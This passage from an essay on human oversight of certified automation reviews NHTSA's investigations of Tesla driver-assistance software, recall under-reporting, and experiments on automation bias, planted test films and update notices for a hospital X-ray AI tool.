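NHTSA opened an investigation of that warning software in October 2024, after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had moved to a more detailed analysis covering 3,203,754 cars (NHTSA, 2026). *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or warned the driver only just before impact.

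The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. It later estimated that the update, had it been installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, which could mean only that the drivers would have been warned earlier. In a statement quoted by The Hill (2026), NHTSA said the available data raised concerns about the software "both as originally deployed and later updated".

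In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the improved version or which cars had it. This makes it impossible to judge whether the repair works, because a crash in a car without the update is not evidence about the update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from July, asks Tesla for the software version in each crash, whether the car had particular updates at the time, and the fleet's monthly mileage in each driving mode. It also asks what Tesla means by "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents. If the regulator had had access to a log of which version each car ran and when, it would have known the software version in each crash two years earlier.

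The same letter raises a problem with relying on drivers to catch the system's errors. The drivers in these crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to step in. Even an attentive driver who sees fog may not know how much of it would impair the cameras.

The investigation was still under way in July. NHTSA has been running a separate investigation since October 2025. It covers nearly 3 million cars and followed more than 50 reports of traffic violations and crashes, according to Fox 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026).

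### The Cybercab audit

Tesla could try to fix Autopilot by making drivers pay more attention, but the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so its safety depends on its own software or on someone stopping it remotely. This makes it more important to examine the evidence before many Cybercabs are on the road.

NHTSA is doing something close to this in its audit of Tesla's certification, which it opened in September. The agency estimates that the audit covers about 1,000 cars, and Tesla plans to expand gradually to more cars and places. If the audit finds that Tesla wrongly treated a safety standard as inapplicable, correcting 1,000 cars will be far easier than correcting two million. An open audit is not evidence that Tesla did anything wrong, and because this one concerns compliance with existing standards, a favourable result would not establish that the cars drive well.

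### What a low recall rate can hide

A product with no recalls may be safe, or nobody may have found its faults. The car investigations give a rough idea of how many complaints don't reach the regulator. For phantom braking, NHTSA's closing document lists 1,182 cars whose owners had complained to the agency, and about 25,900 cars in total when Tesla's own records are included. For the power steering, the agency had received 124 of the 2,388 complaints. In both cases, about one complaint in twenty had gone to the regulator, and the maker held the rest. Neither knows how many drivers had a problem but didn't report it.

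Manufacturers don't learn of every crash either. NHTSA found crashes involving Autopilot that Tesla's cars had not reported to the company. Tesla largely receives crash data only when airbags or similar devices go off, and in 2021 airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that American police recorded. Most of Tesla's competitors have even less data, because they rely mainly on customers to file claims. In the Full Self-Driving investigation, Tesla said limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes, and NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting. The agency has also been examining delays in Tesla's crash reports (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

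In Ren and colleagues' study, 22 of the 43 recalled medical devices had no report in either the American incident database or the European safety notices. The makers may have found the faults through their own tests, or the researchers' search by name may have missed some reports. Either way, a hospital that checked those databases before buying would have found no reports on about half of the recalled devices.

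A product's recall record also depends on how many people use it. Lee and colleagues found that companies listed on a stock exchange made 53.2% of the AI devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch products too early. A simpler explanation is that these companies sell more, so more people can notice a fault. Suppose two X-ray tools have the same hidden fault, and each hospital has a 1% chance of discovering and reporting it in a given year. If 500 hospitals use the first tool, somebody will almost certainly report the fault within the year. If five hospitals use the second, the chance is about 5%. The second tool could easily go a decade without a recall, and a buyer comparing the two records would then wrongly judge it safer.

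## What keeps users checking a certified system

Until someone finds and repairs a fault, the system's users are often the only protection against it. Researchers have tried many ways to keep users attentive, but the ones that are easiest to implement have little effect.

### Telling people to be careful

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) tested an instruction to stay sceptical on 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online. Participants sorted 216 images into two categories, such as real and fake photographs, first alone and then again with advice they thought came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first third of the session. Its accuracy then fell block by block to 75%, 60% and 45%, and returned to 90% for the final third. One group heard that the AI was very good, that it might make some errors and that they should use its advice. The other group also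 heard that human intuition is a useful guide to such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The study measured performance using d′, a score for how well a person tells two categories apart. Someone who is guessing scores 0, and someone who scores 2 without favouring either answer is right about 84% of the time. The advice raised the average score by 0.89 in the first group and by 0.85 in the sceptical group. The difference between the groups amounts to less than one percentage point of accuracy, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The sceptical group did better in one of the four sub-experiments. The instruction therefore did not help, but the evidence of harm is weak. It made people benefit slightly less from correct advice without clearly protecting them from wrong advice.

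According to the paper's abstract, trust rose after the advice got worse, but the results show trust fell and distrust rose. Neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved again. The first drop, from 90% to 75%, hardly changed people's ratings. In percentage points, that drop was 100 times as large as the rise in the X-ray tool's misses, from 0.05% to 0.2% of films.

Other warnings have worked better. *Check the box!*, a paper on hiring software, describes a flight simulation in which people did better after learning about automation bias and being told to verify the system. *Interacting with fallible AI* cites an experiment in which a disclaimer reduced over-reliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout.

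Telling people about an AI system's specific limits, rather than giving a general warning, may do little to bring their trust in line with its performance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Participants received one of five introductions, the fullest of which showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's answer a lot, even though the lesion was the same. The team compared people's trust with the AI's actual performance. Results differed only between the fullest and the barest introductions, and those differences were small and inconsistent.

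Which 15 cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's real performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Part of the difference between those figures arises because the AI's real performance also varied between sets of cases. For the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction added about 5%. Trust did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, perhaps because participants never learned the true diagnoses. The study measured what people said about the AI, so it doesn't show whether they would have checked its answers.

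### Letting people see the system fail

Seeing a system fail has a larger effect on users than being warned that it can, at least in the laboratory. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft with an automated aid. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half also saw it miss two of the ten faults that occurred during training. When the aid first missed a fault in the later test, 18.2% of the students who had seen it fail in training overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others.

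The groups were tiny, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. It had disappeared by the second missed fault, which 18.2% and 22.2% overlooked. The second group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the first had learned in training. In a hospital, such a failure could harm a patient.

The training did not carry over to other kinds of error. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. Radiologists who train only on the X-ray tool's false flags may therefore be no better at noticing the collapsed lungs it misses. They would need examples of false flags, missed collapsed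 lungs and mistakes in the tool's draft reports.

The experiment with 88 students also supports the value of experience, because one early failure made people much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that everyone had been told to cross-check every diagnosis, so the failure must have had an effect beyond that of the instruction.

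Seeing errors can also make people reject good advice. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Some first practised finding the AI's errors in eight cases, half of which came with wrong advice. They then relied on the AI less but did not get better at choosing when to rely on it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people in which an AI made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. People who saw more errors used it less.

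That response is sensible if people see errors at the real rate, but a training session has to show far more errors than normal work would. A trainer who shows radiologists ten missed collapses in an hour should tell them how long the tool normally takes to miss that many. The new detector takes about six weeks across the whole hospital.

### Planting known errors

Airports can give screeners this experience during normal work. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether they noticed. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), regulators in many countries require it. The software measures how many threats screeners catch, and it may also help them catch more by making threats seem less rare.

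People often miss things they rarely see. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers when 1% of cases contained one, but readers found the same cancers when half the cases did. Planted cases can reduce this effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. One ordinary display in ten contained a T, and students found more of these Ts when the researchers added displays that had a T and gave feedback on them. False alarms remained rare.

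When students had to look for both T and O, the planted displays mostly helped them find the letter that appeared in those displays more often. Planting large collapsed lungs would therefore probably do little to help people spot small ones. It might even draw attention away from other problems on the film, though the experiments did not test that.

A simulation of breast screening gave less encouraging results. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared two people reading each image with one person reading it among many planted images, for about the same workload. Adding about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe therefore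 did not recommend a clinical trial. More false alarms could still be worth accepting where a miss does much more harm, but reading that many extra images would be far too expensive for most hospitals.

A hospital needs far fewer planted films if it only wants to measure how well its radiologists catch errors. Suppose it takes 60 old films on which the X-ray tool missed a collapsed lung and adds them, unflagged, to radiologists' ordinary work over three months. The radiologists catch 42, so their estimated catch rate is 70%. The approximate 95% interval is

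*0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60) = 0.70 ± 0.12*

This gives a range of about 58% to 82%. At four minutes each, the 60 films take four hours to read.

The hospital can combine this rate with the tool's misses, which come to 80 collapses a year with the new detector. If radiologists catch 70% of them, 24 get past both, though the interval allows for about 15 to 33. The hospital should have decided beforehand what catch rate it needs. If it had assumed 90%, the result shows that its safeguard is weaker than it thought. It should then tell the provider and arrange second readings of unflagged films from the new detector until the tool is fixed. If it had assumed 75%, the result is compatible with that, and the hospital should keep measuring.

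Next, the hospital should look at the 18 planted films that radiologists missed. If most were bedside films, it could start by giving radiologists more time for those. If radiologists viewed the missed films only briefly, the cause may be their workload. If they looked for several minutes, more time is unlikely to help.

Sixty films are too few to measure the catch rate precisely or to compare individual radiologists. If radiologists caught 48 of the next 60, the rise to 80% could easily be luck. Measuring the rate to within five percentage points would take about 320 films. Comparing individuals is even harder. If ten radiologists each read six planted films, one whose true catch rate is 70% would catch three or fewer about a quarter of the time. In the United States, airport screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard must take remedial training, according to Becker and colleagues.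 A hospital that copied this rule with so few films would often send the wrong people to training.

### Whether planting errors is safe in a hospital

Airport screeners who spot a planted image of a gun learn at once that it was a test. Radiologists also need to be told quickly, because one who spots a planted image of a collapsed lung might phone a ward or order a scan. The software has to reveal the test as soon as the radiologist records a finding, and before anyone else can see the report. The film needs a fictional identity that cannot match a real patient's. The hospital must also have permission to reuse the film, and must keep it out of medical records and research data.

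The hospital should never create the error by hiding a correct flag on a real patient's film. If the test system then failed, that patient could go home with a collapsed lung. Planted films also take time from real patients, so the software should stop adding them when the emergency queue is long.

Staff should agree to the programme in advance. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted images because they thought a clinic could not deceive professional radiologists. A hospital can announce that it plants films without saying which ones. It should also avoid using individual scores in disciplinary decisions, because radiologists who fear punishment may warn each other about planted films they recognise.

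Testing radiologists outside their normal work, as Dratsch and colleagues did in their mammogram experiment, would avoid the risk to patients. But radiologists who know they are taking a test may look harder, and a test with many abnormal films makes abnormalities easier to find. The result would probably overstate how many errors they usually catch. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* is a precedent for testing them during normal work instead, because its low-prevalence readings involved apparently real patients.

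### Asking for a judgement first

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer until the user has recorded their own. The user then has to examine the case and has their own answer to compare with the AI's. According to Ventura and colleagues, earlier research found that this reduces over-reliance and can improve the combined performance of people and AI.

Having users reach their own answer before they see the AI's does not always stop them from deferring to it when it is wrong. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, doctors who had just reported high trust in it switched to its answer 26% of the time, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust.

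Recording a first judgement also takes time. Ten seconds for each of the hospital's 40,000 films a year would add 111 hours of work. The X-ray tool also moves flagged films to the front of the queue, so a radiologist can guess from a film's position whether the tool flagged it, even if the screen hides the flag. The method suits a tool that suggests a diagnosis better than one that sorts cases by urgency.

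However, the recorded judgements are useful in themselves. A hospital could compare them with final diagnoses to count how often the AI turned a wrong answer into a right one, and how often it did the reverse.

### Adjusting help to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether an AI should behave differently when people trust it too much. Doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, and lay people answered science questions. After each of 30 problems, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was above 8, the AI's next answer came with reasons why it might be wrong. When trust was high and the person had first disagreed with the AI, these counter-arguments reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also helped lay people, the only group with whom the researchers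 tried it.

Each group contained only 20 doctors or 30 lay people, and the main experiments used a simulated AI that was right 64% or 71% of the time. A radiologist using a much more accurate tool might justifiably report trust above 8 after almost every film. The counter-arguments would then appear almost every time, and in the experiment they helped people less when they always appeared. Users would also have to keep rating their trust, because the researchers could not reliably infer it from behavior.

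### Monitoring drivers

Cars with partial automation monitor whether the driver is paying attention. A sensor may detect force on the steering wheel, or a camera may track the driver's eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car typically shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and may finally slow down or prevent the driver from turning the automation back on. The early steps give drivers a chance to correct a brief lapse, and the later ones penalize them for ignoring the warnings.

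Drivers who crashed before the Autopilot recall had satisfied the original checks, and NHTSA has apparently still not decided whether the recall's stricter checks work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Tesla as its case study of bias that depends on users' own knowledge and confidence, which a monitoring system can't easily measure. A driver can hold the wheel and look at the road while thinking about something else.

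False alarms are another problem. Suppose a car checks a driver's attention 1,000 times, and the driver is inattentive in 20 of them. The system detects 18 of these lapses but also gives a warning in 3% of the other checks, or about 29 times. Roughly three in five warnings are false, so the driver has some reason to treat them as a nuisance. A less sensitive system would annoy drivers less but miss more lapses.

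Monitoring where a radiologist looks may not work either. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. The participants did not search more thoroughly, and they missed rare targets as often as before.

### What a certificate or update notice could say

A certificate that only says "approved" doesn't tell a radiologist when to check. A short notice on the tool's screen could be more useful. This one assumes that version 2.1 of the X-ray tool has its own certificate:

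| Item | What the notice could say |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The certificate covers version 2.1. This computer is running version 2.1. |
| Approved use | Sorting adult chest X-rays by urgency. The absence of a flag does not rule out a collapsed lung. |
| Expiry date | The certificate is valid until 30 June 2030. |
| What changed | The new version finds more small collapses but mistakes skin folds for them more often. |
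| Old habits that no longer hold | Rereading only the films of patients with emphysema is no longer enough. Also reread films of patients who were lying down. |

The last row matters most to experienced users. Bansal and colleagues found that an update can mislead people who have learned the old version's weak spots. That is a good reason to tell users where the new errors are, but it doesn't show that a notice would solve the problem. The provider can write this row only if it has compared the two versions film by film.

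Researchers seem not to have tested a notice like this, but they have tested simpler labels. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label. Higher ratings increased participants' trust, their intention to use the product and the price they thought it was worth. Participants judged unlabelled products about the same as those with a middle rating.

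This suggests that a tool should display a clear notice when its certificate has expired. If the label disappeared, users might assume the tool was of average quality. But the study did not measure whether people checked a product's output, and a radiologist cannot use a label's colour to decide which films to reread.

### When people stop reading notices

Users who see too many notices stop reading them. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, argues this about labels on AI-generated media, which he compares to cookie banners. He cites experiments in which many people settled into accepting cookies on every site. His article is an opinion piece, and a radiologist has more reason to read a safety notice than a web user has to read a cookie banner. Still, a radiologist who used ten AI tools, each sending a notice with its monthly update, would receive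 120 notices a year.

The provider could reduce this number by not notifying users of updates that don't affect what they should do, and recording those updates where the hospital's technical staff can look them up. It could also show the warning only where it applies. If version 2.1 misses collapses in patients who were lying down, the warning should appear only beside films of patients lying down. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly recommends adding an extra click or a disclaimer at critical points in a decision. If every film required an extra click, users would soon click without thinking.

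Irfan suggests measuring how many people can explain what a label means, and how many draw false reassurance from it. Before an update, the provider of the X-ray tool could show the notice to 50 radiologists and ask which films they would now reread. It should also ask whether they think all the other films are safe to skip, because a warning about one group of patients can make the rest seem safer than they are. If 20 radiologists gave the wrong answer about which films to reread, the provider should rewrite the notice. A month after the update, the provider could use planted films to check whether radiologists had changed what they do.

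### Whether safety should depend on attention

Some of this evidence supports the more radical conclusion that a safe system should not need people to stay alert. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Given the experiments with early failures, that is too strong if it means that training never helps, but none of the measures makes people reliable enough to catch nearly every rare error. Adding a second person may not solve this either. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

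With the new detector, the X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung in one film in 500. If radiologists catch 70% of these, about one film in 1,700 will have a collapse that both they and the tool miss. To reduce that to one in 10,000, they would have to catch 95%. Repairing the tool would reduce its misses to one in 2,000, so patients would be slightly safer with the repaired tool and no checking than with the faulty tool and radiologists who catch 70% of its misses.

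The argument is most convincing where errors are rare, the user has only seconds to react and little else keeps them involved, as with a driver using partial automation on a motorway. It also applies to the night doctors, who are too busy to study each film and may have no radiologist to ask. In such cases, the provider can restrict where the system works or make it stop safely in unfamiliar conditions. For example, the X-ray tool could reject films from an untested detector, and the hospital's software could block a discharge until a radiologist has read the film.

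These safeguards can fail too. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's software for detecting poor camera visibility failed to recognise common conditions that impaired it. A provider that wants to rely on such a safeguard should have to test it as thoroughly as the system it protects.

People check a system better when they have time, can see the evidence themselves and would have to look at it anyway. For example, a radiologist who has just read a film can easily notice that the draft report describes the wrong lung. Errors in drafts may also be frequent enough to keep the radiologist in practice at spotting them. People can notice faults that nobody thought to build a safeguard against, which is a good reason to keep them involved even when the system's safety does not depend on them.
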